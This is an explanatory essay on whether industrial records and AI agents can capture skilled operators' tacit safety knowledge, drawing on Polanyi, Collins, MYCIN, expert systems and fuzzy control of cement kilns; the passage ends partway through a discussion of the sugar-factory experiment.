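# Whether industrial datasets can capture the tacit safety knowledge of skilled operators

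## What tacit knowledge is and what industrial records contain

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. People who run refineries, mines and power stations depend on it to recognise danger, often by signs that no manual lists, such as the sound of a bearing or a smell near a drain. Codification means turning knowledge into rules, text or data that others can store and pass on without the person who has it. Engineers have tried to codify operators' skill since the expert systems of the 1970s, whose builders called the difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The problem has returned because companies and researchers now build AI agents from plant data, and in a few cases let those agents change settings on running equipment.

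*Decision-Making in an Emergency*, an essay on process safety, describes a refinery pump that handled a highly flammable liquid close to a fired heater. The pump's seal failed and liquid sprayed out. A unit supervisor from another part of the refinery was walking past. Instead of retreating to the control room and leaving the matter to the technicians, he went to the pump, shut it down, blocked it in and started the spare. The refinery carried on with only a minor interruption. He acted on the sight of the spray and what he knew about the heater beside it, neither of which a pressure or flow transmitter measures. In such a case, the control system logs one pump stopping and another starting, as it does during a routine changeover, so the averted accident appears in the records as a normal outcome.

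### Knowing how and knowing that

Most later discussion of tacit knowledge rests on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that, which is knowledge of facts such as the boiling point of a solvent, and knowing how, which is the ability to do something well. He drew it in a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued against the view that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. He reasoned that people can consult rules badly, for instance by picking one that does not fit the case. If consulting a rule well required a further rule, that rule would require another, and nobody could ever begin. At some point a person has to act competently without consulting anything, so even the longest operating manual depends on readers who can already do that.

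The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His explanation, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), separates focal awareness, which is attention to a thing as a whole, from subsidiary awareness, which is reliance on details while attending to what they add up to. Cyclists attend to the road while relying on small muscular acts that they cannot list, and they would temporarily lose the skill if they turned their full attention to those acts. Similarly, medical students cannot use a textbook's list of symptoms until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), argues in a passage quoted in *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* that an art nobody can specify in detail cannot be passed on by prescription, and that an art that falls out of use for a generation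 is lost.

Polanyi wrote that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but never the whole skill, because a learner who has practised the separate acts must still find the knack of coordinating them. Two experiments he cited are important for anyone hoping to learn from plant data. In one, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shock, yet named the wrong syllables when the experimenters asked. In the other, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, which the experimenters detected by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. In both experiments, an observer with the right instrument could report what people were responding to or doing, even though the people themselves could not.

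A sign can therefore be tacit for the operator and still be in the data, as when someone reacts to a vibration without knowing it and an accelerometer records the signal. Conversely, an operator who smells solvent can easily say so, but if there is no gas analyser there and nobody writes it down, the plant's records contain nothing. Such a sign is an unrecorded cue. IDC's *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), an article from a market-research firm, conflates tacit knowledge with unrecorded cues when it claims that tacit knowledge "by definition" never reaches a database. The definition concerns what people can state, while a database's contents depend on where sensors are installed and what people enter.

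### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argued that Polanyi's term covers three kinds of knowledge, which he called relational, somatic and collective. He came to the subject by studying how scientists learn to build a laser.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or experts do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes an example from a South Korean test plant that dries air for industrial rooms. Four transmitters there measure dew point, and the one inside the test chamber reads high, so the operators ignore it. They also distrust the relative-humidity sensors below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs. Two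 sentences are enough to tell a newcomer all this, and at that plant somebody had written them down. Without such a note, an agent sees four dew-point readings that appear equally reliable.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Böhle, Milkau and Rose (1992), in *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception*, studied skilled machinists in German engineering firms, who checked for faults by the sound of the machine and mounted workpieces by feel. One said that a gauge matters only for confirming what he can already feel with his hands. Another said that nobody can precisely describe or measure what he hears when a machine runs well. The chapter also mentions reports of workers in highly automated plants who anticipate instrument readings. These are mostly workers' accounts of their own skill, which is weaker evidence than a count of faults caught. Collins thinks that science can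 in principle explain such abilities, because it is the limits of human bodies and reaction times that prevent people from exercising them by following written instructions. His example is cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would fall slowly enough for a rider to balance by following such instructions.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in that community's life. Collins gives the example of a master baker: machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what the people around the baker accept as good bread. Similarly, a plant crew shares a sense of how much seepage from a seal is normal, or how odd a reading must be before someone wakes the supervisor. Two crews on the same equipment can set different limits, and these limits shift over time without anyone announcing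 it.

On Collins's account, only collective tacit knowledge resists codification in principle, and he qualifies even that with "as far as we can foresee", since someone may yet explain how social understanding works. Stephen Turner objected in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that the evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people learn from interacting with one another. If Turner is right, the barrier for a machine looks more like a lack of the right interaction than a limit in principle. In practice, this disagreement matters less than Collins's remark that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. A decision to stop a compressor can draw on an unwritten fact about one sensor, skill at judging the machine by its sound, and the crew's idea of an acceptable risk. Engineers who record only the fact about the sensor may wrongly believe they have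 recorded all the knowledge behind the decision.

### Whether unwritten knowledge is just knowledge not worth writing down

Economists raised a different doubt. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued, in outline, that most so-called tacit knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down costs more than it returns. They added that a group may have absorbed a codebook so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more, and an outsider then mistakes what the group learned from it for tacit skill. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divided the cost into building a model of the thing known, creating a language for it, and writing the messages, and argued that new technology was generally making these cheaper. For a noisy bearing, that means working out which noises go with which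 faults, agreeing on names for the noises, and then making the entries. Speech recognition and language models have made the entries very cheap, but agreeing on the names still takes people who have heard the noises.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that the economists had blurred Ryle's distinction, since writing down a skill is different from writing down a description of the world. They added that a body of knowledge can rarely be completely codified without losing some of its original character, and that the economists were wrong to assume codification is always progress.

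If cost explains the gaps in a plant's records, cheaper sensors and automatic transcription should close most of them, but if some knowledge is lost in converting it to records, part of the gap will remain however cheap recording becomes. Even if the economists are right about cost, managers who weigh costs against visible benefits will tend to record too little safety knowledge, because the benefit of a well-written warning is an accident that does not happen, which company accounts don't show.

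### What each kind of record holds and leaves out

Plant records come in several forms, and they fail in different places.

Sensor histories record chosen quantities at chosen points and intervals. The server at Joo and Kim's plant logs every point about once every 15 seconds. The histories omit anything without a transmitter and much of what happens between samples. Old data also disappear. Two of the incidents Joo and Kim studied happened before the period the database covered, so they had to reconstruct them from values that operators had noted in the plant's journal. Stored values can also be misleading, as when a status flag at the same plant showed normal operation while the drying unit ran through an abnormal cycle.

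Alarm and action logs record what tripped, what someone changed, and when. They seldom record the reason for a change or the alternatives the operator rejected. Turning a valve by hand leaves no entry unless the valve has a position sensor.

Written procedures cover the situations their writers foresaw. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), which draws on problems in manufacturing companies, notes that such documents are often meant for human readers and prevent an AI system from tracing the "why" behind a decision. An experienced reader supplies the reason without noticing, but an AI agent that lacks it cannot tell which steps it may skip when conditions change and which are needed to prevent a death.

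Maintenance notes, which ought to be the richest source on how equipment fails, can leave out most of that information. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, examined a month of work orders from a rice-processing plant. They listed parts, quantities and costs but mostly omitted the symptom, root cause, downtime and action taken. The main description has room for only 40 characters, so an entry reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". Any recorded cause is in an optional remark, such as a note in mixed Hindi and English that there was no grease and the bearing jammed. One elevator needed a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance" within the month, but the system did not link the three orders as one recurring problem. Technicians had also filed some bearing replacements as preventive work and comparable jobs as corrective, which skews any model that treats those labels as accurate.

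The operating journal, in which operators write up incidents, investigations and corrections, comes closest to recording their reasoning. It contains only what someone thought worth writing down, so it is weakest on what a whole shift takes for granted. It is also long; the journal and documents for the one small plant in Joo and Kim's study total about 1.5 million characters.

Incident reports can preserve the signs that the other records lack. A volume of the US Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports* describes how, on May 10, 2020, an operator at the Cyanco plant in Nevada walked over a floor drain, felt vapour on the face and noticed a strong smell of almonds, which is characteristic of hydrogen cyanide. The operator's gas detector also sounded. We know about the smell because the vapour seriously injured the operator. Companies must report a release to the board when it causes a death,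 a serious injury or substantial property damage. The 26 releases in another volume caused 5 deaths, 17 serious injuries and about $697 million of damage. If an operator noticed the same smell, stepped back and came to no harm, the board would have nothing to publish. A model trained on these reports alone would therefore learn the signs of danger almost entirely from cases where people recognised them too late.

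### What safety judgment includes

Safety-relevant judgment includes noticing a sign and interpreting it before choosing the right control action. It also includes knowing when to stop and when to call for help.

The 2019 explosion at the KMCO chemical plant in Texas shows why stopping and calling belong on the list. AIHA's *Employer “Did Not Properly Limit” Emergency Response Role of Operations Staff*, which summarises the Chemical Safety Board's findings, reports that workers in a safe location moved toward a cloud of flammable isobutylene because the company relied on its unit operators to stop releases quickly. Nobody activated the plant alarm that would have told more than 200 people to leave. Radio calls reached most employees but not all of the contract workers. *Decision-Making in an Emergency* compares these workers with the supervisor at the refinery pump and suggests that he, too,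 may have decided wrongly, since he could have died if the liquid had ignited while he stood there. The expectation that a good operator goes to the leak is a fair example of collective tacit knowledge, and an agent that learned everything skilled crews share would also learn bad habits like this one, which put people in danger at KMCO.

Industrial records capture some parts of an operator's judgment better than others. Acting on equipment usually produces a log entry, but noticing and interpreting happen in the operator's head. Staying away from a leak produces no entry, and a radio call enters the data only if the company stores its radio traffic.

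### How an agent gets knowledge from records

One route is to train language models on text. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes a method for turning industrial technical reports into questions and answers for training and testing these models. It cites an average accuracy of 29% on industrial benchmarks for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) fine-tuned on general question-answering data. Training on specialised text should raise such figures, but that text contains what engineers wrote about pumps in general and rarely covers the peculiarities of a particular pump.

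A second route is learning from logged actions or outcomes. In imitation learning, developers train a system to choose the actions that experts chose in recorded situations. Unrecorded cues do damage here that a little notation makes exact. Let *x* stand for the recorded readings, *u* for a cue that nobody recorded, and *a* for the operator's action. The operator chooses *a* in the light of both *x* and *u*, but the log holds only *x* and *a*. The most that a learner can recover from it is

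P(a | x) = Σ_u P(a | x, u) · P(u | x),

the operator's behaviour averaged over the cue. Suppose the readings look the same on 1,000 occasions, and on 10 of them the operator hears a failing bearing and stops the pump. The learner finds a stopping rate of 1%, with nothing to mark out the ten. Its best single guess is to keep running, which matches the operator 99% of the time and fails on every occasion that mattered. The loss shrinks if the cue leaves some trace in the readings, say a slight rise in motor current, because *x* then carries information about *u*.

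Even complete records would leave some difficulties. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for agents that learn from professionals, calls recovering an expert's method from observation an ill-posed problem, because many models of the world fit any finite set of observations. Two operators can make identical choices for a year, for different reasons, and then act differently in the first unusual week. A model that learned from outcomes instead of actions could again be misled by averted accidents. The refinery pump's failed seal would enter the data as a minor interruption, and the model could learn to treat failed seals as harmless.

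The remaining option is to give the agent documents while it works. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes language-model agents that look up technicians' annotations and past signals to reduce common false alarms. An agent can then use a note written yesterday without retraining, but only if the note exists and the agent finds it and takes it into account.

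### Missing, unlearned or unused

When an agent trained on industrial data misjudges a danger that a skilled operator would have caught, the error has three possible explanations, each requiring a different fix.

The records may not contain the knowledge at all. If they would look the same with or without the cue an operator would have relied on, no learning method can extract that cue from them. The cue is separate from the rule for interpreting it. A language model trained on general text can supply the rule that hydrogen cyanide smells of almonds, but it has no information that the air above a particular drain smells of almonds tonight unless an analyser or a person reports it. Capturing the cue requires a new sensor or a conversation with the people who work there.

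Industrial records may contain tacit knowledge that an AI system fails to learn from them. *OntoAct* (2026) introduces a test of this case called Tacit-FLE, set in a simulated factory with one hidden fault. The agent receives maintenance logs that describe local observations, checks, repairs and their results, and must infer from them how components depend on one another before it can fix the right one. The name is slightly misleading, because the designers wrote the logs to support those inferences. A good score would show that an agent can combine information scattered through a record, but would not show whether a real plant's logs contain enough information to do the same.

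An agent may also have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the surrounding passage, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four differently worded questions correctly, two of them asked in reverse. The leading models in the study had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they answered without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) found extreme cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate and still failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The high encoding rates should not carry over to industrial plants, because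 the behaviour of one compressor is much less well documented than facts from Wikipedia, but the gap between having a fact and using it may well carry over. Joo and Kim found a similar problem with documents. When the lessons of past incidents were in a searchable journal, the agents called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

*Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industry agents, holds that an experienced engineer's intuition about a malfunction cannot be fully described in language or captured in data. It asks whether the field should use more powerful models to extract everything from the available data, or build agents that learn from a few high-quality interactions with experts. The answer depends on which of the three failures has occurred. A stronger model can help with knowledge that a weaker one has not learned or does not use. If the cue was never recorded, both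 models have the same readings to work from.

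## Expert systems in medicine and cement making

The most direct way to get a skilled person's knowledge is to ask for it and write down the answer. Computer scientists did this on a large scale when they built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions in one narrow field by applying rules specialists supplied. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built one of the best documented, MYCIN, to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. It eventually held about 450 rules and 1,000 additional facts. They kept these in a knowledge base, separate from the part of the program that applied them, so that someone could add a rule without rewriting the program.

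### One rule from interview to conclusion

A specialist seldom worked on MYCIN alone. A knowledge engineer, who understood the program and had learned enough medicine to ask sensible questions, interviewed the specialist, entered a new rule and reran old cases to check that it had broken nothing else. The specialist then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the two started again. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, describes this process and reproduces a 1974 session in which a user enters Rule 200.

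The user typed a rule with four conditions into MYCIN. The organism is a gram-negative rod (a staining result and a shape, both visible under a microscope). It is anaerobic, so it grows without oxygen. It came from the blood, and "you think the portal was the GI tract". If all four hold, the organism is probably a bacteroides, a bacterium that normally lives in the gut. The user rated the rule's certainty as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN then translated the rule into its own notation and back into English for approval. The printed version has five conditions because it splits the staining result from the shape. It also omits "you think", so a doctor's opinion about how the bacteria got in became a plain statement about the organism.

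During a consultation, MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that end in an organism's name and checked their conditions. If it could not work out a condition from other rules, it asked the doctor, who could add a number to the answer to express their certainty. In a dialogue reproduced in *Knowledge Based Systems*, an overview of the field, a clinician gives the portal of entry as "GI (6)", which means the gastrointestinal tract with a certainty of 6 out of 10.

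Suppose a doctor confirms the other four conditions of Rule 200 outright and answers the last one in this way. MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.9, which gives 0.54 for bacteroides. If a second rule independently supports the same conclusion at 0.3, the program adds that fraction of the remaining doubt:

0.54 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.68.

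After weighing every relevant rule, MYCIN chose drugs to cover the organisms with enough support.

MYCIN's builders got these numbers by asking specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the conditions held, so the numbers are not probabilities. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the answers mixed the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an infection untreated. A 0.9 could mean that an organism was very likely, or that it was fairly likely and deadly if missed. Keeping the two apart would have taken more precision than the specialists were willing or able to give. MYCIN therefore captured some of the specialists' sense of risk, but nobody could later separate it from their beliefs about the facts.

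### MYCIN against the specialists

In two early studies, specialists who knew they were judging a computer approved about 75% of its advice. That figure was hard to interpret because nobody knew how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blind comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's files. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then sent all 100 prescriptions, in random order and uniform format, to eight specialists at other institutions.

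| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
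| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, on just ten cases. The study's statistical test shows that the ten prescribers differed, which is unsurprising because one was a student, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The result is still strong evidence that rules from interviews, combined with published cases and hospital records, can match specialists on a hard task. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the result to MYCIN's thoroughness. It never overlooked a rare disease, and it took into account a week of headaches before admission, a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis.

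The blind study could not show whether a specialist would have noticed something at the bedside that the written summary left out, a limit that matters for industrial data. A doctor had already examined each patient, decided which findings mattered and recorded them. The evaluators and all the prescribers except the treating doctors relied on that summary. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a related complaint from evaluators in the first of the early studies, who could get no adequate "feel" for the patients from a typescript and wondered how the program could. In the blind study, the treating doctors missed no treatable pathogen, though they often gave more drugs than necessary, and the evaluators had to judge their choices without knowing what they had seen.

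### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

Shortliffe's group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978, mostly for practical reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew with each addition to the knowledge base. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. A doctor who knew the decisive fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor in doubt would rather phone a colleague. Doctors also had to take legal responsibility for a prescription, and in a teaching hospital many did not want the help. Buchanan and Shortliffe call their early belief that good performance would be enough "naive".

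MYCIN's developers also refused to publish the rules as a guide for doctors and students. The rules don't separate the decisive factors from those that set the context, and they omit many of the causes that link a finding to a conclusion. William Clancey, who tried to teach students with MYCIN's knowledge base, explored the problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The drug discolours growing teeth, but a doctor would accept that harm if the child would otherwise die. The rule doesn't include this reason, so a reader can't tell from the rule alone when to break it. Plant procedures that omit their reasons have the same weakness.

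### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, argued in the 1970s that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge, and that acquiring this knowledge was the bottleneck. His group had met the problem while building DENDRAL, an earlier program for working out chemical structures. At first, even the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code. Moving facts and rules into a separate knowledge base made them easier to edit but not easier to obtain. The hardest step was getting the expert and the engineer to agree on the relevant concepts before anyone wrote a rule. *Knowledge Engineering* points out that the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems.

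Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, built a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts add their knowledge to an expert system without an engineer. In the demonstration, an expert tells MYCIN that it has named the wrong bacterium. TEIRESIAS shows which rule led to the mistake, asks which of its conditions should have failed, and narrows the fault to one missing rule about the organism's family. Davis argued that such a specific question makes it easier to state a rule that "may never have been explicitly stated". The idea is sensible, but the demonstration doesn't test it, because Davis created the gap by deleting a rule that had already been written. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS.

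According to Donald Waterman's *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986), a more basic difficulty is that experts become less able to describe the knowledge they use as they grow more competent. Paul Johnson had given an example in *What Kind of Expert Should a System Be?* (1983). He studied a professor of medicine who diagnosed patients by a different method from the one he taught. The professor explained that he didn't know how he made a diagnosis but needed something to teach, so he made up plausible methods and hoped that students would turn them into effective ones. A knowledge engineer who interviewed him would have recorded rules that the professor didn't use. This is one case, and Waterman's remark is based on practice, not measurement. Still, *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the field's methods, likewise found that builders often relied too heavily on textbooks and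 on experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky built two systems for diagnosing soybean diseases, one using a plant pathologist's stated rules and the other using rules that an algorithm derived from diagnosed cases. The derived rules put the correct disease first in about 97% of test cases, compared with about 72% for the expert's rules. According to *Knowledge Based Systems*, the expert agreed that the derived rules were better than his. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from industrial records, because the cases contained knowledge that the expert had not managed to put into rules. The cases contained that knowledge because someone had described each diseased plant on a standard form that already listed the relevant signs.

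Tom Gruber, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem, holds in *Knowledge Acquisition* that the bottleneck was the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. It does not explain very well why MYCIN had no users, since its builders did get good rules. It also did not stop the most profitable early system, R1 (later called XCON), which checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that R1 grew from about 750 rules to 3,500, took more than 50 person-years, and handled over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Getting the knowledge was slow and expensive but worth the money for a task that recurred every day, and the system repaid its development cost every few months.

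### Whether experts follow rules at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, believed that the builders of expert systems had misunderstood expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages of skill, illustrated partly with driving. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also uses signs that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a wet bend too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide.

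On this account, learners need rules but experts no longer use them. If an engineer insists on rules, the expert falls back on those learned as a beginner, and the resulting program should perform at about a beginner's level. Feigenbaum himself noticed something similar. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck describe experts who agree with a rule but add that anyone who has seen enough cases knows it isn't really true.

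As evidence, the brothers reported an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers that he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. If he had been working through rules, the addition should have interfered with his play. This was one informal test of one player, and it shows at most that Kaplan did not need conscious calculation. He could still have been applying something like rules unconsciously.

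MYCIN's scores are evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' view. The program was made of rules and did as well as faculty specialists, rather than beginners, so at least in that field stated rules were enough for expert results. Its builders had never intended it to think as doctors do. The brothers could answer that the evaluation began after doctors had turned each patient into a page of findings, and that recognising what matters in a patient is the skill they had in mind. Both sides can be right. Rule 200, for example, requires a person to judge where the bacteria entered, and after that a simple calculation is enough.

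A. d'Agapeyeff, whose firm Expertech sold tools for building expert systems, denied that experts are usually inarticulate. His paper *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on some 2,000 knowledge bases and reports that a confident expert, in familiar surroundings and with enough prompting, "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". He agrees that experts cannot recall their know-how at will, so he recommends letting them watch a draft program fail. An unfamiliar combination of facts can lead an expert to state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Later researchers developed the related Critical Decision Method, in which experts go back over real incidents.

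D'Agapeyeff calls his evidence mainly anecdotal, and he had products to sell. Many of his examples also come from loans, insurance and regulations, where the work already arrives as words and figures. His point most relevant to safety, made only in passing, is that experts have many important checks on their own conclusions that they do not routinely volunteer. An engineer who collects the rules for reaching an answer can easily miss these checks, and the program will perform equally well without them in ordinary cases.

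One of his industrial examples avoids the problem of describing what an operator sees. British Petroleum distributed a system for diagnosing burner faults to its 30 refineries and linked it to pictures of different flames. The operator looked at the real flame and picked the picture it resembled. The company had codified what each flame meant but still relied on the operator to recognize it.

### Systems that do not represent their own limits

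Human specialists usually have some idea of where their competence ends, but Bobrow and colleagues warned that single-task expert systems often do not specify the limits of their knowledge. They described MYCIN as shallow because it linked symptoms to diseases by short chains of rules and had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, entered into MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but nobody had thought to add a rule connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy, since no doctor would need to be told. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), McCarthy gave a more dangerous example. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend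 two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by rapid loss of fluid, which MYCIN's rules for choosing drugs did not address, so the patient could die long before the course ended.

Its certainty factors do not protect against such errors. They measure how strongly the rules support a conclusion, assuming the rules were meant for the case. Advice on cholera can carry a high certainty and still omit the most important treatment. As a remedy, Bobrow and colleagues say the knowledge engineer must work out with the expert when the knowledge no longer applies. That is difficult in an interview because it means asking experts to list situations they have never had to think about.

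Tacit safety knowledge is even harder to capture when the dangers are rare. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to collect test cases and watch experts solve them, because this shows what knowledge the experts actually use. But they noted that cases are hard to collect for a problem that occurs only every six months, and they concluded that expert systems suit routine work and not "exotic and rare" tasks. In a well-run plant, most situations that call for safety judgment occur less often than every six months. XCON became profitable because staff corrected its rules after each of many mistakes, but that approach cannot be used where a single mistake can kill someone.

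Disagreement among experts can make their knowledge harder to capture. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret borehole measurements of the tilt of rock layers. Late in the project, its builders learned that the specialist who had supplied the first rules worked quite differently from several of his colleagues. A program built from one person's knowledge contains that person's blind spots, and its rules don't show where they are.

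### Verbal rules that ran a steam engine and cement kilns

Codification had one of its clearest successes in process control. In London, Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian set out to build a machine that would learn to control a small steam engine and its boiler. Learning took too long, so they started the machine with rules in ordinary language, much as an instructor would brief a new operator. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975) reports that these rules alone worked far better than expected. *Knowledge Based Systems* adds that they outperformed controllers derived from classical control theory, and that the machine learned only worse strategies when its learning component took over.

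Ordinary rules contain words such as "big" and "slightly". Mamdani and Assilian handled these with fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. In fuzzy logic a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. One of the steam-engine rules says, in effect:

If the pressure is far above its target, and is not already falling at a medium or fast rate, reduce the heat a lot.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, "far above" begins to apply when the pressure is 1 unit over target and applies fully at 6 units, rising linearly in between. At 4 units over, it is true to degree (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.6. The pressure is also falling slightly, which counts as a medium fall to degree 0.3 and as a fast fall to degree 0. "Medium or fast" takes the larger value, 0.3, and "not" subtracts it from 1, leaving 0.7. "And" takes the smaller of the two conditions' values, so the whole rule applies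 to degree 0.6.

Other rules apply at the same time. Suppose one of them says to reduce the heat a little when the pressure is slightly above target, and it applies to degree 0.2. If "a lot" means 6 units of heat and "a little" means 2, a weighted average gives

(0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 5 units.

Many later controllers average in roughly this way, while Mamdani and Assilian chose the action with the highest degree of support. The controller then measures the pressure again and repeats the calculation. The second condition of the rule captures a skill that beginners lack. When the pressure is high but already falling, an experienced operator holds back to avoid overshooting, instead of continuing to cut the heat as a beginner would.

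Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard applied fuzzy control to cement kilns at the Danish engineering company F.L. Smidth and described the work in *Control of a Cement Kiln by Fuzzy Logic* (1982). A cement kiln is a long, slowly rotating tube in which a flame heats ground rock to around 1,450 °C. Its behaviour was too complicated for the mathematical models that conventional controllers needed, so operators ran it by experience. F.L. Smidth later sold fuzzy controllers to cement works, one of the first commercial uses of the technique.

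Much of the operators' knowledge already existed in writing. *Knowledge Based Systems* quotes a training manual for lime kilns, which work similarly to cement kilns. If the temperature in the burning zone is drastically low, the operator should reduce both the kiln speed and the fuel. If it is slightly low, the operator should increase the fan speed and the fuel. The two rules change the fuel in opposite directions, so the operator has to know where "slightly" ends and "drastically" begins. If a controller rates both words as half true and averages two equal changes, it will leave the fuel alone, which neither rule recommends. The manual supplied the rules, but people who knew the kiln still had to set the boundaries and adjust them on the running plant.

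Codification was enough here, though it caused so much trouble elsewhere, partly because the important signs were available as measurements. Kiln operators traditionally looked through a window at the glow of the burning zone, but the heat also affects the load on the motor that turns the kiln. As the material gets hotter, more of it melts and sticks, so it rides higher up the turning wall and the motor has to work harder. A controller can therefore use the motor's load as a substitute for the glow. In the notation of the previous section, the readings *x* contained information about the cue *u*.

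Feedback also made precision less important. If a rule cuts the heat by 5 units when 4 would have been right, the small error shows up in the next reading and the controller corrects it. MYCIN could not correct its errors this way within a consultation. The situations that the kiln rules covered also came up constantly, so engineers could find out within days whether a rule worked. None of these conditions holds for a decision such as whether to evacuate a building. The kiln controllers are good evidence that operators can state how they keep a process steady, but weak evidence that they can state how they recognise that something has gone badly wrong.

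### Running a sugar factory without being able to explain it

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, psychologists at Oxford, put the link between control and description to an experimental test. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), they asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 and saw the resulting output. The aim was to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. Unknown to the participants, the output followed a simple equation:

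P_t = 2W_t − P_{t−1} + e,

where P is output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and e is a random −1, 0 or +1. The program kept output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons.

The minus sign makes the factory hard to understand. Ignoring the random part, a manager who starts from an output of 6,000 tons and sensibly hires 900 workers gets 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, output then alternates between 6,000 and 12,000 tons. The manager can succeed by choosing a workforce about halfway between the last output and the target, which from 6,000 tons means 700 or 800 workers. Because of the random element, any output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a success.

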